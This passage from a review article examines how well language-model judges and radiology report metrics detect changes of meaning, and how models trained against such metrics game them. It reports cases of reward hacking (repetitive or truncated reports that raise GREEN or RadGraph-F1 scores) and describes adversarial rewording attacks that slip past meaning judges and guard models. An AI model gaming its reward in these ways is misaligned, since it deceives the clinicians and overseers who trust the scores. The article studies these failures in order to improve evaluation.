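| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

In one pass, seven of the eight models caught more than 90% of the errors, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted well over half of the harmless pairs. A judge that flagged 70% of pairs at random would catch 70% of the errors and accept 30% of the harmless pairs, so the two figures would add up to 100%. Qwen3-8B caught 96.5% of the errors but accepted only 8% of the harmless pairs, for a total of 104.5%, so its high catch rate mostly reflects flagging nearly every pair.

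MedGemma's total of 58% is lower than guessing would give, possibly in part because of the scoring rule. As Lu and colleagues write the rule, a pair counts as harmless only if the model lists at least one insignificant difference and no serious ones. The prompt allows a model to leave the lists empty if it finds no errors, but the rule has no class for that answer. A model that correctly listed no errors for a harmless rewording could therefore be marked wrong, which would make its invariance look worse than it is.

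### Cut-offs for metrics that give a score

Metrics such as BLEU and GREEN give a score, so Lu and colleagues needed a cut-off below which a pair counts as containing a significant error. For each metric, they tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that maximised the lower of the two accuracies. They chose it on the same 400 pairs they used for the test, which slightly favours these metrics. The table also gives the average scores that *ReEvalMed* reported for both halves of the data, on a scale of 0 to 100.

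| Metric | Average score, significant errors | Average score, harmless changes | Errors caught | Harmless pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | – | – | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| FineRadScore | – | – | 86.5% | 68.5% |
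| CRIMSON | – | – | 75.0% | 80.5% |

BLEU does far worse than guessing because it usually gives higher scores to the reports with significant errors. Reversing the rule, so that a high score means a significant error, would make it right about 81% of the time. This result reflects how the test pairs were built more than it reflects BLEU. For pairs with a significant error, *ReEvalMed* kept most of the surrounding report, so the two texts share many words. For harmless pairs, it often cut the surrounding text so that metrics wouldn't give high scores just because the reports looked alike. The amount of shared text is therefore a strong clue to whether a pair contains a significant error. A judge could do well on this test by treating close similarity as a sign of danger, but that rule would be unsafe in a hospital.

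### Two passes and extra training

Lu and colleagues also tried having models find differences and rate their importance in separate steps. The model first listed all the differences, then rated each one using criteria for that type of error. GPT-5.1 improved, as its acceptance rate for harmless pairs rose by 27 percentage points while its detection rate for errors fell by only 3.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter and Gemini 3 Pro much more lenient. Averaged over both halves of the data, three models got better, four got worse and one stayed the same.

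One reason for the mixed results is that a single mistaken rating flags the whole report. Suppose the first pass lists six harmless differences and the second pass has a 10% chance of wrongly rating each one as significant. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and it rises with a longer list. The second pass also can't recover an error that the first one missed. Lu and colleagues also found many unclassifiable answers from Gemini and LingShu, so some of the changes in the table may come from formatting problems.

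Training had a clearer effect. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4,000 report pairs, half with significant errors and half with harmless changes, and trained the two smallest models on them. After training, MedGemma-4B caught 75.5% of the errors and accepted 80% of the harmless pairs in one pass, about the same as CRIMSON. A clinician rejected 28 of 400 sampled training pairs, including one labelled as a significant error even though its two reports were identical.

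The judges did much better on a smaller set of 50 pairs based on reports from Open-i, another collection of chest X-rays. Qwen3-8B accepted 76% of the harmless changes, compared with 8% on *ReEvalMed*, and still caught every error. Untrained MedGemma-4B accepted 92%, compared with 9%. Lu and colleagues point out that Open-i's reports are short and simple. The figures are rough because there were only 25 pairs of each kind, but the differences from *ReEvalMed* are far too large to be due to chance. How often a judge objects to harmless changes therefore depends on the test set as well as the model.

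### Judges of scientific claims miss most small changes

Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem when they asked seven language models to judge whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Each judge graded the original sentence and an edited one. To make the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each judge's grades that kept its S at 0.90 or higher. The average S was then 0.945, but the average R was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes.

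The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.093. These figures include some noise. Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, and about 8% of the harmless edits also changed its verdict. Subtracting the changes caused by harmless edits leaves roughly 48 points of real sensitivity for Haiku and 7 for Llama.

The table shows how often the judges noticed each kind of edit. The examples are illustrations based on the sentence "In some older adults who took it early, the drug may have shortened colds."

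| Edit | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | some older adults → all older adults | 0.445 |
| Wider subject area | colds → colds and flu | 0.445 |
| Condition removed | "who took it early" deleted | 0.379 |
| Single observation made general | may have shortened → may shorten | 0.358 |
| Wider population | older adults → adults | 0.299 |
| Intensifier added | may have shortened → may have greatly shortened | 0.235 |
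| Hedge removed | may have shortened → shortened | 0.210 |

Chen and colleagues divide these edits into those that make a claim cover more cases and those that make it sound more certain. The judges noticed 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that strengthened it. All seven judges noticed widening more often, though for one the difference was only 0.003. However, the judges noticed a removed condition, which counts as strengthening, more often than two of the edits that widen a claim. The paper's abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate affects the two groups in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists this experiment as not yet done.

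The figures for individual edits are more convincing because people confirmed that the edits changed what the sentence claimed. Three annotators labelled 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless entered the test. One problem was that the language model writing the harmless edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound more certain. Chen and colleagues also dropped every edit that only added detail or length, because the annotators disagreed too much about whether the claim had changed.

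Tests that skip this step can mark a judge wrong when it is right. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) proposes a two-sided test for reports on spine MRI scans, and its example of a harmless paraphrase replaces "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion". In standard spine terminology, a protrusion is a type of herniated disc and a bulge is not, so a judge should detect the difference. Edits meant to be serious can also turn out to be minor. In the body CT benchmark by Corbière and colleagues, radiologists rated many invented findings insignificant.

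### What can a program predict without understanding the texts?

Judges miss many changes of meaning, yet they score well on established benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the benchmarks' answers could be predicted from surface features. To test this idea, they trained three deliberately limited programs to predict which of two answers a benchmark labelled as better. One used only the length of a text, another used counts of punctuation, digits, hedging words and similar features, and the third used short sequences of characters.

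Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the programs were right 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's votes may therefore have learned only these surface patterns. Trying to remove one pattern can also create another. RewardBench's developers tried to stop models from scoring well by favouring long answers, and as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

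These benchmarks test preferences between answers, so the percentages don't apply directly to judges of meaning. But the same weakness exists elsewhere, as the reversed BLEU rule shows for *ReEvalMed*. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step at which a recorded task went wrong. A classifier that looked at the text of each step separately found the right step in all 285 records, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 58.6%. The judges were supposed to follow how one step led to the next, but the labels could be predicted without doing so.

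### Why do the two studies point in opposite directions?

Radiology judges flag too many edits, while claim judges flag too few. The evidence suggests this is mainly because the studies used different cut-offs and different kinds of edit. Lu and colleagues tested none of the same judges as Chen and colleagues, so nobody can calculate how much each cause contributes.

Chen and colleagues required every judge to leave its verdict unchanged after at least 90% of harmless edits. In the radiology study, none of the eight untrained models accepted that many harmless pairs, in one pass or two. The two studies therefore measured judges at opposite ends of the trade-off between ignoring harmless rewording and catching changes of meaning. This is enough to explain why the radiology study found too many alarms and Chen and colleagues found too few.

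It doesn't explain the whole difference, though. After training, MedGemma-4B accepted 90.5% of the harmless radiology pairs in two passes and detected 66.5% of the errors. At a similar level of invariance, the claim judges detected 32% of changes on average and 56% at best. MedGemma's training included similar errors, which may account for part of its lead.

**The kind of edit.** Many of the significant errors in *ReEvalMed* change an explicit fact, such as the side of the body or the size of a mass, while the edits to scientific claims are often subtle, such as deleting "may". Other studies also find that judges react differently to different edits. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in passages from Wikipedia and asked seven language models to rate the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. Every model lowered its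 score most when the edit added a negation, less when it replaced a name, and least when it swapped "and" and "or". *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an automated auditor detected substituted reasoning (0.770) but could not reliably distinguish a change of scope from a faithful paraphrase (0.617).

The studies also disagree about which edits are harmless. *ReEvalMed* treats the change from a "possible" to a "likely" infiltrate as insignificant, while Chen and colleagues count an increase in certainty as a change of meaning. A judge that ignored small shifts in certainty would be right in one study and wrong in the other. Some of *ReEvalMed*'s harmless changes add a fact, such as a slightly raised right diaphragm. A radiology judge that flags this has correctly detected the added finding but overestimated its importance.

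The radiology judges compared two reports, while the claim judges graded one sentence at a time. Seeing both texts at once can help a judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge score chatbot answers one by one, and it gave tied scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. With two answers to choose from, choosing the one the judge scored higher achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring. This rose to 61% when the judge compared the answers directly.

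But that study was about the quality of answers, and seeing both texts did not solve the problem for scientific claims. While preparing their edits, Chen and colleagues showed a separate language model the original and edited sentences together and asked whether the new one claimed more. The model flagged only 24.1% of the edits that widened a claim and 8.8% of those that strengthened it. People had not checked all of these pairs, but they confirmed about 85% of such edits in a labelled sample, so faulty edits can't explain most of the misses.

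In an earlier version of the process, the model rejected all 12 strengthened claims. Its notes mentioned the change each time but described it as unimportant. The model had detected the differences, so the problem was again the cut-off, which was too high.

The one-pass radiology prompt tells the model to identify all "clinically significant and insignificant errors", which implies that there are errors to find and could make a judge flag more. Lu and colleagues did not test a more neutral wording, but they did use GPT-5.1 in several procedures. With the one-pass prompt, it caught 98.5% of the errors and accepted 42.5% of the harmless pairs. As the model behind FineRadScore, it caught 86.5% and accepted 68.5%. The language model and the reports were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions and the way the procedure turns answers into verdicts.

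*JudgeSense* (2026) found that merely rewording a judge's instructions reduced its agreement with itself on every task tested, by more than random variation between runs would explain. But when Aksoy and colleagues changed how their prompt defined similarity, the effects changed in size but not direction. So instructions seem to work mostly by shifting the cut-off for similarity. Changing them is unlikely to make a judge that barely responds to a missing hedge treat it like a missing "not".

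### Have newer models solved the problem?

The judges in both studies are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and newer models are more consistent in some ways. In the study by Aksoy and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores depended heavily on where in the passage the changed sentence was. When the edit was a negation, moving it from one end of the passage to the other shifted the distribution of scores by up to 16.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the shift was always below 3 points. GPT-4o also clustered its scores at the boundaries of the bands described in the prompt, so in the longest passages 78% of its scores were one of six numbers.

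But GPT-5.6 Sol also gave almost perfect similarity scores to 19-sentence passages in which the middle sentence had been negated. It may have detected the change and still scored the passages highly because the other 18 sentences were identical. A tester who accepted every pair with a score above 90 would still accept these passages, even though one statement had been reversed. All seven models gave higher scores as passages got longer, so the same cut-off is easier to meet for long prompts than for short ones.

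The surrounding text also affects scores. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and edit, scores were higher, by up to 9.7 points, when the altered sentence was placed among sentences from an unrelated article. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that this is because the altered sentence can contradict a related passage. A judge may therefore give higher scores when an attacker surrounds a changed request with irrelevant text.

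Aksoy and colleagues did not include harmless rewordings, so we can't calculate S for these models from their results. *Auditing Failure Attribution* partly tests invariance. When another language model paraphrased the reasoning at the faulty step, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy went from 58.6% to 58.9%. This suggests that paraphrasing has little effect on its average accuracy, though individual answers may still have changed.

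## What happens when a system is optimised against the metric?

In the tests described so far, the metrics mostly scored reports that weren't written to earn a high score. High-scoring reports of this kind are usually good, but that can change when a model is trained to raise the score. The model writes many versions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether they are better or the metric just scores them too highly. When the score rises but the reports don't improve, researchers call it metric gaming or reward hacking.

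Training a model against a metric is riskier than using the metric to choose among ordinary reports. Suppose a metric's score is the report's real quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Kendall's tau between score and quality is then 0.5, a respectable value for a radiology metric. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of several reports on the same X-ray, on average half of its score advantage comes from better quality and half from error, so the choice still helps. But training can change the kinds of report the model writes. If the model learns a habit that reliably increases the error, the score can keep rising while quality stays the same or falls. The tau of 0.5 doesn't reflect this risk, because it was measured on ordinary reports that contained no examples of the habit.

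### Repetition raised GREEN's scores

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used metrics as a cheap substitute for radiologists' opinions. CheXagent, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, produced four reports on each of 80,000 X-rays. GREEN scored each report against the radiologist's, and the best and worst of the four became a preferred and a rejected example. Hein and colleagues then trained CheXagent on these pairs with five algorithms. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reports more likely relative to the rejected ones.

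When Hein and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, DPO increased the average report from 55.8 to 140.2 words, about 2.5 times the original length. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. The other algorithms lengthened the reports by 13–100%, and the one that doubled them was a version of DPO with a built-in penalty for length. The team noticed the problem when they plotted GREEN scores against report length. They read the reports and found that most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, either exactly or in other words. This would have been hard to predict from the training examples, because the average lengths of the preferred and rejected reports differed by only 6.9%.

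GREEN's formula may explain why repetition raises the score. A report with two matched findings and two significant errors scores 2/4, or 0.5. If the report repeats the two matched findings and GREEN's language model counts them again, the score rises to 4/6, or 0.67, though the doctor has learned nothing new.

To correct for this, Hein and colleagues divided GREEN by the report's relative length whenever it was longer than the reference:

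*length-controlled GREEN = GREEN ÷ max(words in the candidate ÷ words in the reference, 1)*

The researchers used the new score only to choose between training settings, because making new examples and retraining would have taken too many resources. The DPO model they chose this way wrote reports averaging 68.7 words. The correction still allows a report to repeat itself without penalty until it reaches the reference's length.

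The training probably also brought real improvements. CheXagent's average F1 score on CheXbert's disease labels, which were not used as a reward, rose from 47.9 to as much as 51.7 when the training examples were chosen using GREEN. It rose further, to 54.6, when they were chosen using BERTScore, even though GREEN agrees more closely with radiologists on ReXVal. Hein and colleagues suggest that CheXagent may have exploited GREEN more.

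The same pattern did not appear with a newer model, CheXagent-2. GREEN was the better metric for training it, and its reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, close to the radiologists' average. In one case that a radiologist marked up, the trained model reported small effusions on both sides that the untrained model had missed.

### Short reports and strings of medical terms

A metric can also reward reports for leaving out too much. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) trained a chest X-ray model called RadVLM with four different rewards. The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several reports on the same X-ray (eight in this study) and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. *CheXalign* fixed its examples before training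 began. With GRPO, the model keeps writing new reports as it changes, so there are more opportunities for training to exploit a metric's weaknesses.

In the results table, GLEU is a variant of BLEU, and a lower RadCliQ score is better. The pooled CheXbert score gives common diseases more weight, while the mean over labels weights all 14 labels equally.

| Reward | RadGraph-F1 | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, mean over labels | GREEN | RadCliQ | Characters per report |
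|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 53.3 | 26.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 59.2 | 29.9 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 61.6 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 59.2 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Using RadGraph-F1 as the reward raised the RadGraph-F1 score by 1.1 points, but it worsened every other metric and cut the reports to less than half their length. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. RadGraph-F1 alone would have shown a small improvement, but they could see the problem because they also computed the other metrics and counted the characters in the reports.

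Oddly, the other three rewards raised RadGraph-F1 by more than the RadGraph-F1 reward did. One likely reason is that the reward used the "complete" version of the metric, which also requires the relations between entities to match, while the test used a more lenient "partial" version. The model may therefore have improved more on the version it trained on.

The F1 formula may help explain the short reports. Adding an item to a report raises the expected F1 only if the item's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.2, the chance has to be above 10%. Phrases that radiologists use in most reports easily exceed this threshold, but a detailed description of an unusual finding may not, however important the finding is. Requiring the relations to match as well lowers the chance for every item, so leaving an item out more often gives a higher expected F1.

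Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, show another weakness of RadGraph-F1, which can score a jumble of words above a readable report. In their example, the reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones. A readable report with nearly the same content scores 0.500. A jumble that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" scores 0.750, because RadGraph doesn't require grammatical sentences. BLEU ranks the two correctly, at 0.167 and 0.029. Guo and colleagues don't say that a trained model wrote the jumble, so the example shows that the weakness exists, but not that training against the metric would lead a model to exploit it.

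When Guo and colleagues trained a model with RadGraph-F1 as the reward, the result was much better than in the RadVLM study. The other metrics improved slightly; for example, the F1 score for disease labels rose from 0.474 to 0.480, though a BLEU reward raised it to 0.506. Both studies penalized the model for moving away from its starting version, but Guo and colleagues gave this penalty more weight (0.05–0.12, compared with 0.01 for RadVLM) and also removed very short reports from the training data. Either difference may have prevented the reports from shrinking, so a metric's weakness alone doesn't determine whether a model will exploit it.

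### Do gains on every metric mean better reports?

The RadCliQ, BERTScore and GLEU rewards each improved all seven metrics in the RadVLM study. This is evidence that optimising a flawed metric doesn't always ruin the reports. GREEN rose by 3.6–4.6 points, even though none of these rewards included it. Scores for the disease labels also improved, including the mean over labels, so the gains weren't confined to common diseases. The reports did not get noticeably longer, although Gundersen and colleagues warn that length may partly explain why GREEN was higher with the BERTScore and GLEU rewards than with RadCliQ.

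However, the improvements on the seven metrics are not independent evidence, because RadCliQ is partly made up of BERTScore and RadGraph-F1, and all seven compare the candidate report with the same reference. None uses the X-ray. A model can therefore improve on all of them by learning a hospital's usual phrases and which normal findings its radiologists tend to mention.

Another result from the same study suggests that this happens. Gundersen and colleagues used the RadCliQ reward to train Qwen3-VL, a general model they had not first trained on chest X-ray reports. Its RadGraph-F1 doubled from 10.8 to 22.5, and its RadCliQ score became better than those of all six existing medical models they tested. But its mean score over the disease labels rose only from 20.4 to 22.3, still below all six medical models, which scored between 28.3 and 39.2. The comparison with the medical models favours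 Qwen3-VL somewhat, because it learned the format of the test reports in training.

Guo and colleagues had their model write four reports on each X-ray and checked whether BLEU and the F1 score for disease labels gave the same report the highest score. The two metrics agreed in 61.9% of cases before the model was trained with BLEU as the reward, and in 78.2% afterwards. This makes it less likely that the model had learned to exploit BLEU at the expense of the diagnoses, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that both metrics share.

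The RadVLM reports probably improved in both substance and style. Radiologists would have to check reports from before and after training against the X-rays to find out how much each improved, without knowing which reports came from after training. Gundersen and colleagues used only automated metrics.

### Can padding fool a metric?

Testers can look for some weaknesses without training a model. Corbière and colleagues added text to all 200 candidate reports in ReXVal and rescored them with GREEN and RadMatch. They compared the new scores with the radiologists' original counts of all errors.

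| Added to each report | Change in GREEN score | GREEN's tau | Change in RadMatch's errors per report | RadMatch's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.62 | – | 0.80 |
| The same report again | +0.08 | 0.63 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| Five general normal statements | −0.06 | 0.54 | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | 0.23 | +2.33 | 0.52 |

Repeating the report raised GREEN by 0.08, about as much as DPO training did in *CheXalign* (from 0.249 to 0.325, with the settings that limited length). The two figures come from different reports, but they show that repetition alone can produce an increase that looks like real progress. RadMatch barely changed because it gives no extra credit when a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again.

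GREEN's agreement with radiologists, measured by tau, did not fall when the reports were doubled. Doubling padded every report in the same way, so their order stayed about the same. Tau therefore can't detect this weakness, even when the test includes the padded reports. The problem appears only when some of the systems being compared repeat text more than others.

The hedged statements had the opposite effect, making scores worse on both metrics, so training on either would discourage them. But they also cut RadMatch's agreement with radiologists (tau) from 0.80 to 0.52. If RadMatch had counted the same number of extra errors in every report, the reports' order and tau would not have changed, so the number, which averaged 2.33, must have varied. Some of this variation may be correct, since an added statement can match one patient's reference and not another's. The radiologists' counts were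 for the original reports, so the drop doesn't prove that RadMatch judged the padded ones badly. However, the 0.80 may not apply to a system that hedges much more than the reports in ReXVal do.

Corbière and colleagues tested padding on existing reports, not on a model trained against RadMatch. If such a model often made mistakes, it could improve its score by saying less, because RadMatch's main score gives no credit for correct findings.

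### A report written without the scan

Corbière and colleagues measured how well a system can score without looking at the scan. They used a "normal template", a text built from normal reports in each dataset's training data. It describes only normal findings and is the same for every patient. They compared it with 13 models that write CT reports, each tested on up to four datasets, for a total of 41 runs.

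In 38 of the 41 runs, the model's reports had significantly more errors than the template, by up to 3.2 per report. The model beat the template in two runs and matched it in one. It did worse than the template in all 27 runs on datasets it had not trained on, and in 11 of the 14 runs on datasets it had. Chest X-ray models did somewhat better, but they beat the template in only 6 of their 30 runs.

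A model beats the template only if it correctly reports more significant findings than it invents. On Merlin-CT, a set of abdominal scans, the template made 5.34 significant errors per report, nearly all of them omissions. The best model, nnFoundationViT, reduced the omissions to 4.07 but added 1.31 unsupported claims, for a total of 5.38. Some models made claims that can't have come from the scan. One model, also called Merlin, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate.

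The template is useless for diagnosis. On AMOS-MM, another set of abdominal scans, it conveyed none of the significant findings, yet it had the lowest error count of all the systems. An empty report had the same count. A developer who trained a CT model only to reduce this count could therefore end up with a model that reports nothing. Corbière and colleagues say the count has to be read together with the recall of significant findings.

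The result also depends on counting an invented finding as heavily as a missed one. If invented findings counted half as much, 7 of the 41 runs would beat the template, and if they counted a quarter as much, 13 would. Some of the "invented" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out.

The template also ranked first by GREEN, RadGraph-F1 and BERTScore on three of the four CT datasets. But it ranked last by CheXbert's disease labels on both datasets where Corbière and colleagues computed them, because it never names a disease. A developer who reports a gain after training should therefore also report the template's score. If the trained model scores no higher than the template, its score isn't evidence that it uses the scan.

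### The rule for unmentioned findings

RadMatch treats a finding that a report doesn't mention as absent. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a rule can change how much a model seems to gain from training. The researchers trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A second language model, the checker, decided whether the checklist supported a sentence from a report, without seeing the image. The first model earned a reward when the checker's verdict agreed with the disease labels that a program had extracted from the report.

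To measure the gain, Vosoughi and colleagues used pairs of X-rays whose labels differed only in the finding the sentence described. Their score is the checker's accuracy on the X-rays that fit the sentence plus its accuracy on those that don't, minus 1. A checker that ignores the image scores 0.

The models often left findings out of their checklists. During training, a program added these findings and marked them as absent before the checker read the list. The table shows the gain from training, in percentage points, when two checkers read the same saved checklists with and without these additions. The filled-in checklists also listed the findings in a fixed order.

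| Checker | Gaps left as they were | Gaps filled in as absent |
|---|---|---|
| The checker that supplied the reward | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| MedGemma, which had no part in training | 7.0 | 3.1 |

MedGemma measured almost twice as large a gain as the training checker when the gaps were left open, but only about half as large a gain when they were filled in. Neither checker's own change was statistically clear, but the difference between the two changes was, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.5). On a separate group of patients, the difference was 7.7 points. Checkers differ in how they treat findings that the checklist doesn't mention. When the labels marked such a finding as absent, the eight checkers that Vosoughi and colleagues tried accepted a sentence saying it was absent in anywhere from 1% to 97% of cases.

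The study also contains a clear case of metric gaming. In an early version, a checklist with any formatting mistake earned no reward. The model learned to write complete, valid checklists, but the findings it marked as present hardly changed. Vosoughi and colleagues then had a program repair the formatting before the checker read the list. In a later experiment, they subtracted points for unmentioned findings. The checklists became complete again, but the model showed no detectable improvement in telling the X-rays apart.

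Yet the main training did work. On patients the model had not seen before, the score rose by 11.8 points when measured with MedGemma and by 12.6 with a simple rule-based check. Neither had supplied the reward, and both showed a larger gain than the 6.6 points measured with the training checker. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the training checker, that checker should have shown the largest gain. The labels came from the reports, though, so the study doesn't establish that the model reads X-rays more accurately by a radiologist's standard.

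### Training, picking outputs and tuning to a leaderboard

The risks of optimising against a metric depend on how developers do it. Training on the metric changes how the model writes. If the model learns to repeat itself, it will also do so in reports on new patients, where nobody is computing the metric.

Picking the best of several outputs doesn't change the model, so the developer can choose only from reports that the model already writes. This makes an extreme result such as the 140-word reports less likely. The risk grows with the number of outputs, because a larger set is more likely to include a report that the metric badly overrates. GREEN and most other radiology metrics need a radiologist's report for comparison, so a hospital can't use them to choose between drafts for a new patient. In red-teaming, an attacker selects outputs in the same way when they try many prompts and keep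 the ones that a judge scores as successes.

Developers tune a system to a leaderboard by trying different models, prompts and training settings and keeping the version with the highest score. *CheXalign* shows how much the choice of settings can matter, although it used the validation part of a public dataset and not a leaderboard. With training examples picked using GREEN in both cases, choosing the settings by GREEN gave reports of 140 words, and choosing them by the length-controlled score gave reports of 69 words.

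Repeated testing on the same leaderboard can also favour a version that happens to suit the reports in it. That advantage would disappear on new reports, so testing on them would reveal it, but not a flaw such as repetition, which raises GREEN's score on new reports too. Averaging over thousands of reports wouldn't reveal such a flaw either, because it cancels random errors but not an error that favours the same system every time. To detect it, developers need a metric with different weaknesses, or radiologists to read the reports.

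## How well do meaning judges work in red-teaming studies?

An attack that searches for rewordings selects for those that pass a meaning judge, just as training selects for reports that score well on a radiology metric. The search keeps any rewording that changes the model's answer and passes the judge. A rewording that changes the question's meaning, but that the judge wrongly accepts, meets both conditions, so the search tends to find the judge's mistakes. Researchers first encountered this problem when attacking text classifiers, before chatbots became common.

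### Early attacks relied on similarity cut-offs

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words in a review with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its verdict on whether the review is positive. Both programs check that the meaning is preserved by using embeddings and a similarity cut-off. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's verdict changed from positive to negative, but most human readers would probably also judge the new wording negative.

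Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. Earlier studies had often asked only how "similar" the two texts were, which can mislead because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

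The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter cut-offs and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The grammar checker caused part of this drop, so the drop doesn't measure changes of meaning alone. The old cut-offs had also made TextFooler's search method look better than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack's did better when both had to meet the same conditions.

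In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem on a larger scale. They applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, such as recognizing sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At least four of five annotators still chose the original answer for only about 10% of the resulting examples. Not all of the other 90% changed the meaning, since some were ambiguous or misled the annotators. But an example that people also get wrong, or can't agree on, is weak evidence against a model. ELECTRA, a strong language model at the time, scored 93 on the ordinary tasks and 42 on the examples that passed, although the selection favoured hard examples because each had to fool several other models.

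No single method replaced the early cut-offs. Wang and colleagues kept some automatic limits, such as rejecting examples with more than 15% of the words changed, but only as a first filter before people checked the rest. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a page from the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for such attacks, recommends deriving the cut-offs from human evaluation. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human evaluation to estimate a "real" attack success rate, but notes that people sometimes disagree about whether two sentences are similar.

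More recent studies often use cosine similarity only to narrow the search, and have an entailment model or a large language model make the final decision. Sharma and colleagues tried different cosine cut-offs, and even at the strictest one, their language-model judge rejected most of the rewordings that had seemed to succeed. If those rejections were correct, cosine similarity was a poor filter here.

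### Did researchers check their judges on the right texts?

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tests whether guard models, which decide whether a chatbot's response is safe, change their verdicts when the response is paraphrased. The test needs a meaning judge to confirm that each paraphrase means the same as the original. The table compares the paper's check of this judge with the checks in three studies introduced earlier. A positive verdict from a meaning judge is "same meaning", so the true positive rate is the share of equivalent pairs that the judge accepts.

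| Study | Texts the judge has to compare | Texts that people labelled | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Questions and their rewordings | 150 examples from the study's own attacks | 82% and 89% (two annotators) | 88% and 81% |
| Gong and colleagues | Model answers and their rewrites | 100 rewrites from the data for training the rewriter | 90% | 72% |
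| Pinneri and Louizos | Chatbot responses and their paraphrases | 1,379 general sentence pairs | 64% | 57% |
| Tran | Prompts and their altered versions | None | – | – |

**Reworded questions.** Sharma and colleagues used the most suitable texts, a sample of the rewordings that their judge had to assess. The judge agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.64, compared with 0.63). However, the sample mixes all the attack methods, and some check for equivalence during the search, which gives them more chances to find rewordings that a judge wrongly accepts. Precision could be lower for those methods, and lower still for the attacks that succeeded.

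One published example of a successful rewording changes "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The new question adds a condition, and the model replied that it couldn't answer from the passages. The method with the highest success rates on most models and datasets keeps the original wording and adds up to three tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the question. Sharma and colleagues treat these additions as harmless by definition because they contain no information. But a stray "A" can suggest a different task. When it was added, one small model answered with a list of options from A to D, as if the question came from a multiple-choice exam.

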